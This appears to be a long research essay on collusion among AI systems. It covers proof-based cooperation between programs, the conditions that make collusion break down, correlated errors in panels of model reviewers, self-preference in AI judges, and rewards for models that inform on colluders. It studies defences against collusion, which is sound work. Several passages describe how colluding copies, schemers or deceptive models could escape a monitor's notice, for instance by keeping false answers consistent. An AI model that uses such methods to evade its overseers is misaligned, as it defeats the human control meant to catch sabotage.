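The rule is also fragile. Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy, or rewriting it in another programming language, is enough to make both copies defect. AI systems from different developers could not use the rule to collude.

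Barasz and colleagues found a way for programs to cooperate with others unlike themselves. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If those axioms never prove anything false, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is much less obvious, because each one's move seems to depend on the other's, and one might expect both searches to fail. Let X mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and Y mean "the second FairBot cooperates".

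1. By design, a proof of Y makes X true, and a proof of X makes Y true.
2. A proof of "X and Y" would therefore make "X and Y" true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2, since it follows from the programs' code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if arithmetic proves "a proof of S would make S true", then it also proves S. So it proves "X and Y".

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. The argument depends on what the programs do, not on how they are written, so it also works across programming languages. FairBot's one weakness, from a selfish player's point of view, is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program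 that always cooperates.

These programs can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch proved a version of the result for programs that search only for proofs up to a set length. Two different programs will cooperate if each is built to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and if both search far enough. Each must search further the longer the other's code is, and the theorem shows that a sufficient length exists but not that it is practical.

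Critch also uses these programs to challenge causal decision theory. Two FairBots on separate computers have no effect on each other's output, so a causal theorist would tell one of them to defect and get the payoff of 5. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, so no program can get that payoff by defecting against it.

A program could also simulate the other program to see what it does, but two programs that did this would simulate each other forever. They can avoid this by cooperating without running the simulation with some small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise copying what the simulated opponent does. The chain of simulations then eventually reaches a program that simply cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this family of programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program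 Equilibria*. The programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave alike, but they still need to be able to run the opponent's code.

### Language models in games with visible programs

Reading an opponent's code has proved difficult. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

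Language models are better at predicting a program's behavior from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when class names and comments were hidden, and 84 percent when every name in the code was scrambled.

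They then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, and let each copy see its opponent's previous program before writing the next. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting. Some copies were told to deceive when it would raise their score. These wrote programs designed to mislead but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread through a population, either honest cooperators or deceivers could take over a repeated prisoner's dilemma and stay dominant. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, simple payoff-maximisers displaced both, so seeing an opponent's code didn't guarantee cooperation.

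Glass wrote nine strategies as short documents in plain English instead of code. For each pair, a language model decided whether a player following the first document would share money with a player following the second. The strategy that shares only with players who would share with it scored highest, and one that never shares scored lowest. But the set-up guarantees that players do what their documents say. Real colluders would have to establish that each will follow its stated strategy, since a model can write a cooperative statement and then ignore it.

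### Whether neural networks can be read in this way

The theorems concern programs whose code determines their behaviour in a way that another program can analyse. A neural network's code, in this sense, is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. But a deployed language model normally has no access to its own weights. Even with access, it would have to work out what the numbers do, which human researchers can do only in small part. Glass considers it hopeless in practice to construct formal proofs about a program written by an adversary, even for ordinary software.

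The test for identical text looks more promising, because comparing two files requires no understanding of them. Two agents could compare short digital fingerprints of their weights. They would also have to compare their instructions and the software around them, since these affect what a model does. Somebody would then have to confirm that each fingerprint belongs to the model that is running. Whoever operates the computers is best placed to do this, and for most colluders that would be the overseer or someone answerable to the overseer.

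A network could also write a short, readable program to act on its behalf, as Kimi K2 did. The program binds the network only if the network gives up the power to act in any other way. For example, a colluder that gives a program control of a bank account makes a credible promise about the money, but not about what it will tell the overseer.

### Merging goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively on decision theory, has discussed a more radical solution, in which AI systems merge. Two systems with goals U_A and U_B would build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of the two,

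U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B,

where the weight w reflects their bargaining power. Both would watch the construction, transfer everything they control to the successor, and shut down. Neither would have to know the other's true code, because both would rely only on the successor, which they had built together.

The formula may not divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose one system's goal is to make staples, the other's is to make paperclips, and doubling the matter used for either goal doubles its value. With w = 0.6, the successor would turn everything into staples, because each unit of matter counts for more that way. With w = 0.5, all possible divisions would score equally. Such systems would have to write the division itself into the successor's goal or have the successor toss a coin. If each system instead values a share x of the universe at √x, the successor gives the first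 system a share of w²/(w² + (1 − w)²), which is 69 percent for w = 0.6.

Merging replaces the problem of trust with several others. Each system must state its own goal exactly, but a neural network may not contain its goals as a formula. Each system may also gain by misreporting its goal during the bargaining. Finally, the two must know how to build a system that reliably pursues the goal they specify, which human developers do not yet know how to do.

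Two AI systems under human supervision can't openly build a successor and transfer their resources to it. At first they can only promise to do so once the humans have lost control, and until then each must trust the other to keep its promise. Yudkowsky tries to solve this problem with his example of a successor hidden inside a design for machinery.

### Whether verification would also help the overseer

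Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that every method he has seen proposed for creating trust between AIs is dual-use, meaning it would also help human oversight. For example, if AI systems plot by email, the overseer can read their messages, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. He also doubts that systems with different owners would be transparent to one another, whereas each owner has an obvious reason to inspect its own. He sees a connection between how hard it is for AIs to trust each other and how hard it is for people to align them, so a scenario in which trust is easy and alignment is nearly impossible needs an explanation.

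The objection applies to each of the methods above. An overseer can predict what a copy would do by running another copy in the same situation. People and their tools can also inspect a program that one AI can read, and a small, well-tested piece of software can check a formal proof that is far too long for a person to follow. Systems that could build a successor with exactly the goals they specify would have the technique that human developers need most.

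The usual reply is that the overseer must understand what the systems show. Proof-checking software can confirm that a successor will maximise some quantity F, but a person still has to judge whether F is desirable, and F's definition may be as hard to interpret as the network itself. The AIs also have no reason to share their methods honestly. If one offered a technique for specifying goals, an overseer who couldn't have invented it might miss a deliberate flaw. People have no source code to show, so even an overseer who could verify the AIs could not give them the same assurance.

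The strength of Kulveit's objection depends on the capability gap between the models and their overseer. Today's models coordinate through ordinary language and short programs, which people can read, and the overseer often controls the machines that run them, so the objection is strong for now. It is weaker for systems that can analyse each other's weights much better than people can. Copies that cooperate by reasoning about each other are a harder case at any level of ability, because they exchange nothing an overseer could intercept. Running another copy as a test would expose them only if that copy couldn't tell the test from a real situation.

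## Conditions under which collusion breaks down

If AI systems collude only under certain conditions, an overseer can try to remove those conditions. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, Drexler (2019) argues that this would be fairly easy. He asks how an overseer could get trustworthy answers from a group of superhuman question-answering systems when any of them might answer deceptively. He assumes that developers can build such systems and control what information each one receives.

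The report lists five pairs of conditions. In each pair, one condition helps colluders and the other hinders them. Drexler added a sixth pair, about communication, when he restated the argument in 2022, and his essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) repeats all six.

| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
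| Sensitivity to defectors | the plot survives some defections | a single defection ruins it |
| Diversity | systems share histories and objectives | histories differ and objectives conflict |
| Communication | any system can contact any other | information flows through a few fixed channels |
| Repetition | systems meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each system decides once and sees little |
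| Shared knowledge | all of them know the conditions above, and know that the others do | systems lack knowledge of their strategic situation |

Whether adding AI systems makes collusion harder depends on how many of them the plot needs. If all ten reviewers of the chemical plant must approve it, the plotters need all ten, and every extra reviewer is another possible informant. But if a plot needs only ten accomplices, they are easier to find among a thousand systems than among twelve. One critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a coup doesn't need everyone's support and a rebel can more easily gather enough of it in a large circle.

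Collusion is more likely to break down when the models reason differently and have different goals. Models that reason alike can predict each other, and models with the same goal have no incentive to stop colluding. An overseer could use models with different training, and reward a critic for finding the faults that a designer is rewarded for avoiding.

The overseer might restrict communication by showing each reviewer the design but not the other reviews. Drexler adds that systems without access to a common clock would struggle to coordinate the timing of their actions. Critics doubt that developers can restrict contact between models that work over the internet, where most of the commercial value is. The agents in Anthropic's market game matched prices without any private channel, so a designer also has to limit what the systems can observe of each other's behaviour.

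Colluders who interact repeatedly can punish betrayal, but a model that keeps no memory between questions can't. Developers can also limit shared knowledge by training a system on the chemistry it needs but not on who else will review the plant. This is hard with language models, which learn from much of the text ever written. Drexler accepts the difficulty but replies that it weakens only one of six obstacles to collusion.

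He also argues that engineers have other reasons to choose the arrangements that hinder collusion, because competing proposals improve quality, varied critics catch more mistakes, and fixed models give stable results. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how a large project might work this way. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose among them with advice from competing critics, specialised agents would carry out small pieces of the work, and other systems would monitor the results.

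### What one workable arrangement would prove

Drexler argues against the claim that highly capable AI systems will collude however people arrange them. A single arrangement in which they would not collude is enough to refute this claim, so he dismisses objections that describe a similar arrangement and explain why that one would fail. To defend the claim, a critic would have to show that every arrangement, or nearly every one, fails.

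The logic is sound, but Drexler doesn't prove that his arrangement would work. He lists conditions that make collusion harder and judges that together they would be enough. His wording has become more cautious. In 2019 he called collusion "fragile and easily disrupted", but in the 2025 essay he says that conditions can make it either robust or fragile.

Drexler's critics grant that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a traitor, but they doubt that developers using today's training methods will end up with such a set. People deciding which safety methods to fund or rely on need to know how likely the systems that companies actually build are to collude, and showing that such a set is possible doesn't establish that probability. The critics add that twenty minds much cleverer than their designer may find a way to cooperate that the designer overlooked. For example,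 each might estimate how likely systems like itself are to cooperate, and join in if the estimate is high enough. Drexler answers that systems this clever would also work out that some of the others are unlike them and have adversarial jobs, and would conclude that collusion is too risky.

Developers often choose the conditions in the left-hand column. For example, Anthropic's 45 security-testing agents shared a forum over many steps so they could pool their findings. Drexler's claim that good engineering favours the other column is more convincing for systems that answer single questions than for teams of long-running agents.

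Critics also ask what systems too weak to collude could accomplish before stronger ones arrive. Drexler answers that they could help people design, test and build defences in advance, so that any plans later systems made would have limited effect.

### The arithmetic of breaking ranks

Suppose 20 models must all stay silent about a faulty valve, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. A model might report it because its training made it more honest than the others, because the overseer offers a reward, or by mistake. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. With 100 models, it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent.

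A plot among 20 models that would succeed 60 percent of the time if all of them stayed silent succeeds only about 22 percent of the time once the risk that one of them talks is included. A potential colluder can calculate this too, so joining is worth less to it.

Whether the plot survives depends heavily on how many defections it takes for the overseer to react. If the overseer reacts only to the third complaint, a plot among 20 models survives 92 percent of the time, and a plot among 100 survives 12 percent. Stopping at the first objection would block more plots, but it would also block many sound designs, because honest reviewers make mistakes. If each of 20 honest reviewers has an independent 5 percent chance of objecting to a sound design, the design gets through only 36 percent of the time. Stopping at every objection is therefore practical only if the overseer has some way to check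 objections.

The assumption of independence does most of the work in these figures. Twenty copies of one model in the same situation may all break ranks or all stay silent, in which case the chance of silence is 95 percent for any number of copies. To model something in between, suppose that with probability r all the models follow one shared draw, and otherwise each decides independently. Then r is also the correlation between any two models' choices, and the chance that nobody breaks ranks is

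0.95r + (1 − r)·0.95ⁿ.

| Number of models | Independent | r = 0.36 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 35% | 57% |

The chance of silence never falls below 0.95r, however many models the overseer adds. In the last column, this minimum is 57 percent. The exact figures depend on how the correlation arises. If the tendency to break ranks instead varies smoothly from one situation to another (a beta-binomial model), the chance of silence at a correlation of 0.6 is 86 percent with 20 models and 82 percent with 100.

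### How many opinions a panel contains

Correlation also reduces what an overseer learns from honest reviewers. The average of n independent opinions, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If every pair of opinions has correlation r, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The panel is therefore worth as much as a smaller panel of independent members, whose size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

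Twenty models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 20/12.4, or about 1.6, independent opinions. Adding more models at the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent.

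The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some pairs are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too, but even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on similar tasks.

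Other panels also count as fewer independent votes than they have members. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, so they count as about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members. By the same formula, the three forecasting models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, whose errors have an average correlation of 0.77, count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1.

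Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as spotting planted bugs in programs. They estimate a correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. This is the correlation between hidden scores that they assume underlie the votes, and it is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves. For evenly split votes, 0.6 on their scale corresponds to about 0.41 on Kohli's.

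They also calculate how often a majority vote would still be wrong if the panel were endlessly large. If each model is right with probability p and the correlation between hidden scores is ρ, the error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the limit is about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for one model. Independent voters would drive it to zero.

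Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with some dissent if models' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Collusion could produce this pattern. Suppose 20 honest reviewers unanimously approve a sound design 36 percent of the time, as above, and a faulty design backed by 20 colluders gets unanimous approval 71 percent of the time, as in the table. Unanimous approval would then be about twice as likely for the faulty design.

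### How alike models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Errors were more alike between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They were also more alike between more accurate models, even when those models came from different companies and had different architectures.

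Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure designed to remove the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure therefore compares observed agreement, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

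κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Goel and colleagues measured agreement between models on a scale where 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

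An overseer who has measured how similar two models are on one task can't assume that the result carries over to another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of just 0.12 across 62 questions, while several other leading models clustered tightly. In Kohli's panel, however, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60.

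Choosing reviewers from different companies can make their errors less correlated, but the benefit varies between studies. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and keeping just the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective size to 1.9 judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

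Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may help so little. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two reviewers accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between those errors. They both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with activation probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state instead of its words. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, shared errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Lowering the error rates can reduce shared errors more than lowering the correlation does. If both error rates are 20 percent, the same drop in correlation reduces shared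 errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, while halving both error rates and keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2 percent.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without an answer key by checking for contradictions. If two reviewers both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both are wrong about one of the statements. This check misses reviewers who consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so colluders could evade it by keeping their answers consistent.

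All of these studies measure models' mistakes, not their willingness to defect from a colluding group. Similarity in mistakes may not predict whether models are equally honest or share a goal. The results give good reason to doubt that models would defect independently, but the correlation between their decisions to defect could be higher or lower than 0.4.

### When one model judges another

Models also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key, and the average correlation between similarity and score was 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real ability, but a relationship remained for every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B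 right 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The study does not show that similarity caused the higher marks.

Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given. Judges also underrate stronger models, because they reject correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. This second error is a problem for an overseer who wants a weaker, more trusted model to check a stronger one.

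A model's preference for its own work may resemble collusion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* measured this preference using criteria that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes a test. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer if it was their own. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so on programming tests, although it judged 97 percent of those tests correctly overall. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Using a reviewer from the same model family may not help, since the model judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a medical study, favoured their family's answers about as much as their own.

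Much of the measured bias toward a judge's own answers may come from uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is better, and may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose that one too. Uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference in the four earlier experiments they reproduced, though some bias remained.

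In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten recent models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then score one another's picks. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, their self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the picks and excluded two judges that gave at least 81 percent of their ratings to two adjacent scores. But labelling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true.

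The effect is more dangerous when a model monitors its own actions. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated an action as safer when they had just taken it than when they saw it in a fresh conversation. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted malicious instruction if it had just written the change itself. Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, unlike the labels in Chae's experiment. Khullar and colleagues think this bias probably has a different cause from deliberate collusion, although in both cases the overseer sees a monitor that raises no alarm. Starting a new conversation for the review reduces the bias, but it would not stop a colluder that recognised its partner's work.

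### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model are the hardest case for Drexler's argument that collusion breaks down. His critics argue that copies which treat their choices as linked have no reason to betray each other, and that nobody knows how to build a model that reliably treats its copy as a stranger. Drexler agrees that copies require care, and he recommends that overseers count them as a single source of information, because copies given the same question will give the same answer, deceptive or not.

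When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, the median correlation between its hidden scores was 1.00, and a majority vote of three samples was almost no better than a single sample. Giving copies of a model different instructions makes them less alike, but *SynthAVE* found that changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family.

Drexler describes ways to limit collusion between copies of a model. Cutting communication between copies can stop a plot that requires new information only one of them has. An overseer can also save a copy's state and rerun it from that point under many variations, which makes some lies risky because the copy can't distinguish the run that counts from the others. For the jobs that most need independence, such as criticising a design or auditing an agent, the overseer can use models that are not copies of the one they check.

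### Pairs and large ensembles

Some researchers accept Drexler's argument that collusion breaks down in large, carefully designed groups, but agree with Yudkowsky that pairs are likely to collude. On this view, if two systems debate each other with few constraints, the probability that they collude approaches 1 as they become more capable. Each model in a pair has to coordinate with only one other, and there are fewer models that might reveal the collusion. If each model independently has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, two models will both stay silent about 90 percent of the time, while twenty will all stay silent about 36 percent of the time.

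The measurements make this position harder to apply, because twenty models from today's leading companies may amount to two or three independent opinions. A larger group offers protection only if its members differ in ways that affect whether they would expose a plot, and developers can't yet measure those differences directly.

One proposal relies less on such differences because it uses AI systems only to speed up algorithms whose answers are correct whatever the AI suggests. For example, a program might search for proof that the pressure in the chemical plant can never exceed a safe limit, with an AI recommending where to look first. Bad recommendations would slow the search or stop it from finishing, but they could not make the program accept a false proof. The systems would also have little opportunity to signal to each other through their recommendations. The overseer would still need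 a correct mathematical description of the plant, including the valve.

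## Rewarding a model that informs on the others

An overseer who can't count on the models to differ can try rewarding one of them for informing on the others. The standard economic model of the human version of this problem goes back to Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). A principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. In one of Tirole's examples, a worker makes parts, an engineer tests a sample of them, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive.

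If the owner can see every payment, they can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. The owner then pays the worker less when the engineer finds more faulty parts. But the worker may secretly pay the engineer to report fewer. Tirole shows that hidden payments can make the engineer worthless to the owner, who would then do better not to hire one.

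### The price of a report

The owner can respond by paying the engineer for bad news. Suppose the agent gains G from concealing a fault, and only a fraction k of any side payment reaches the supervisor in a useful form. The supervisor can then get at most kG for staying silent, so the reward R for reporting must satisfy

R ≥ kG.

If the agent gains 10 from concealment and a side payment loses a fifth of its value, the supervisor can get at most 10 × 0.8 = 8. The principal must therefore offer at least 8, and slightly more to break the tie. Side payments lose value partly because, as Tirole notes, they mostly take forms other than money, and a favour often benefits the recipient less than it burdens the person doing it.

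The principal can also lower the reward needed by reducing G or k. Tying less of the agent's pay to the supervisor's report reduces G. Frequently replacing the supervisor reduces k, since people who work together for years find it easier to trade favours. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and move civil servants around. He also cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers when reporting to managers.

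Extra reviewers help if the agent has to bribe all of them. An agent who gains 10 can pay each of ten reviewers at most 1, which is worth only 0.8 to the reviewer who receives it, so a reward just above 0.8 for the first reviewer to report would break the deal. This assumes that the reviewers don't care whether the plot succeeds. If each of them also values its success at 10, the agent doesn't have to pay them anything, and the overseer has to offer each more than 10.

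The agent may also pay a supervisor not to inspect. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it when inspection is cheap and likely to produce information. When inspection is expensive, the reward must make it worthwhile for the supervisor to inspect as well as to report.

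### Scoring reports against each other

An overseer who cannot check the reports might reward each model according to how well its report fits the others'. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, design rewards of this kind for AI agents. One of their examples fits the chemical plant well. Half of all designs are sound, and neither of two reviewers sees a fault in them. In a faulty design, exactly one reviewer sees the fault. Both reviewers would like to approve everything, but one part of the reward cancels that preference. The other part is a score:

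| A reviewer's report | If the other reports no fault | If the other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer that sees a fault knows that the other saw none. If the other is honest, the first reviewer scores 1 by reporting the fault and 7/9 by hiding it. A reviewer that sees no fault expects to score 5/9 by saying so and 1/3 by inventing one. Honesty scores 2/9 more in both cases.

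This guarantee covers only a reviewer who deviates alone. If the two reviewers agree beforehand never to report a fault, every faulty design passes review and each reviewer always scores 7/9, which is more than the average of 2/3 they get when both are honest. The agreement is fragile, because a reviewer who sees a fault could gain 2/9 by reporting it. But two copies of the same model that expect each other to make the same choice might well keep the agreement.

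Economists have studied the efficiency lost in preventing such agreements. In *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, Martimort and Laffont (1997) analyse agents who can make side deals but hide information from each other, which makes the deals harder to strike. In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), they consider agents whose private information is correlated, like that of the two reviewers. The principal could reach the most efficient outcome without collusion, but the best scheme that withstands collusion falls short of it. This loss disappears as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

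### Cartel leniency

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to try to turn firms that secretly fix prices against each other. The first firm to confess and provide evidence escapes punishment, while later ones get a reduced penalty or no reduction at all.

Suppose a cartel is worth 20 to each of its two members, the fine is 100, and investigators have a 10 percent chance of discovering the cartel unaided. If both firms stay silent, each expects to gain 20 − (0.1 × 100) = 10. A firm that confesses first gets 0, and a firm whose partner confesses first loses 100. If x is the probability that the partner will confess, silence is worth 10(1 − x) − 100x, which is below zero once x exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. A small doubt about the partner is enough to make a firm confess. However, two firms that fully trust each other will stay silent, since 10 is better than 0. To change that,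 the authority would have to pay a confessor more than 10 on top of immunity.

Idowu and colleagues report that the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European trucks cartel, while the European Commission fined other members a total of €2.93 billion. Leniency can therefore uncover a cartel, but it is much harder to establish whether it deters cartels, because nobody can count the ones that never formed or never came to light. A rise in confessions might mean that authorities are catching a larger share of cartels, or that there are more cartels to catch. The trucks cartel had run for years before MAN revealed it. Idowu and colleagues also cite experience in US financial regulation suggesting that paying informants a share of the fines can bring in substantially more good tips.

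AI agents could abuse leniency in ways that firms would find difficult. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Developers can easily reset or copy an agent, which weakens any threat of future punishment. An agent that learned to collude through training may have no internal representation of "collusion" to report.

### An experiment with paid informants

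Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, tested rewards for informing on ten simulated robots controlled by language models. Two to five robots at a time could collude, for example by reserving tasks for each other. Every robot paid a deposit on joining, and an informant received the deposits of the robots it exposed.

With no deposit, the robots always colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, robots running Google's Gemini stopped colluding once the deposit reached 1,000, ten times the payment for a task, while those running DeepSeek needed 2,000. The deposit deterred collusion less when there was no reward for informing. At a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised the collusion rate of the robots running ChatGPT from 53 to 67 percent. This fits the cartel example, in which, with punishment alone, no member gains by informing while the others stay silent.

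Colluders can discourage informing by making each member post a deposit that it loses if it informs. Liu and colleagues counter this with anonymous reports, using a cryptographic signature that shows only that some member of the group signed. When they removed anonymity at a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate rose from 63 to 85 percent. But anonymity gives little protection in a conspiracy of two, because the betrayed partner knows who informed. The payoffs were simulated, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models respond to stated incentives than that a model with its own hidden aims would accept a payment.

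### What an overseer could offer

A firm wants money and fears fines, but an overseer may not know what a model wants. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes a way to pay "schemers", models that secretly work against their developers. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for judging whether the model had kept its side of the deal. It would then spend the money as the model wished, provided this did no harm. In return, the model might stop sabotaging research or reveal the signals that colluding models use to recognise each other.

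The proposal is aimed at models with less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a model should expect a more capable successor to replace it, and the successor may have different aims. The model could help the successor and hope for a reward, but it can't negotiate with a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas it can negotiate with people now. Redwood Research compares helping the successor to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, which has had mixed results.

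One useful deal would be to ask a retired model to review its old work and point out where its copies had colluded to sabotage safety research. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* gives this example and argues that evidence of misalignment is the easiest thing to trade for, because people can often check it immediately. A promise not to attempt a takeover is much harder to check. There may be little time for such deals if models quickly go from too weak to offer anything useful to too powerful to need a deal.

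Developers could try to make models easier to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training them to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. As in the earlier takeover calculation, such a model would accept a smaller payment instead of attempting a risky rebellion. But developers would need this part of the training to succeed in a model whose other aims they had failed to control.

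### Why a model might not believe the offer

A model has good reasons to doubt a human promise to reward it for informing. It isn't a legal person, so it can't sue or securely own property. Its developer can train it on invented documents, so the offer could be a test. If the model admits to colluding, the developer might retrain it without rewarding it. Even sincere people may lack the authority to keep their word, since a company can't commit its government or future generations.

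As in the takeover calculation, the overseer must offer more if the model doubts it will receive the reward. If the model expects to receive it with probability c, the minimum offer is kG/c, so a 50 percent chance raises the minimum from 8 to 16. Raising the offer helps only up to a point, because the model may find an implausibly generous one harder to believe.

*A taxonomy of barriers* favours payments that the model can verify at once and the developer can't take back. It also suggests telling every model to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating doesn't reveal whether it is. Redwood Research proposes a rule that developers never lie to a model when its instructions contain a marker that only developers can produce. Keeping small promises now would also give later models a record to judge developers by.

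These measures conflict with some current safety work. Researchers often test models in fictional situations, and as researchers get better at deceiving models, a model has less reason to believe a real offer. Technology for making promises binding could also help models collude, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it can enable extortion.

### Whether one informant could expose the rest

Rewards could work because people may need to win over only one of the colluding models. That model might have evidence that anyone could understand, such as records of a model trying to copy itself to an outside computer, or an experiment showing that a model knew the right answer but gave a wrong one.

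Pessimists reply that colluders can offer a model more than people can, since no company could match a share in control of the future. But the risk that the plot fails, or that the winners refuse to share, reduces k, just as doubts about people reduce c. An overseer's best chance of recruiting an informant is therefore early on, when the plot is unlikely to succeed and the colluders have little reason to trust each other.

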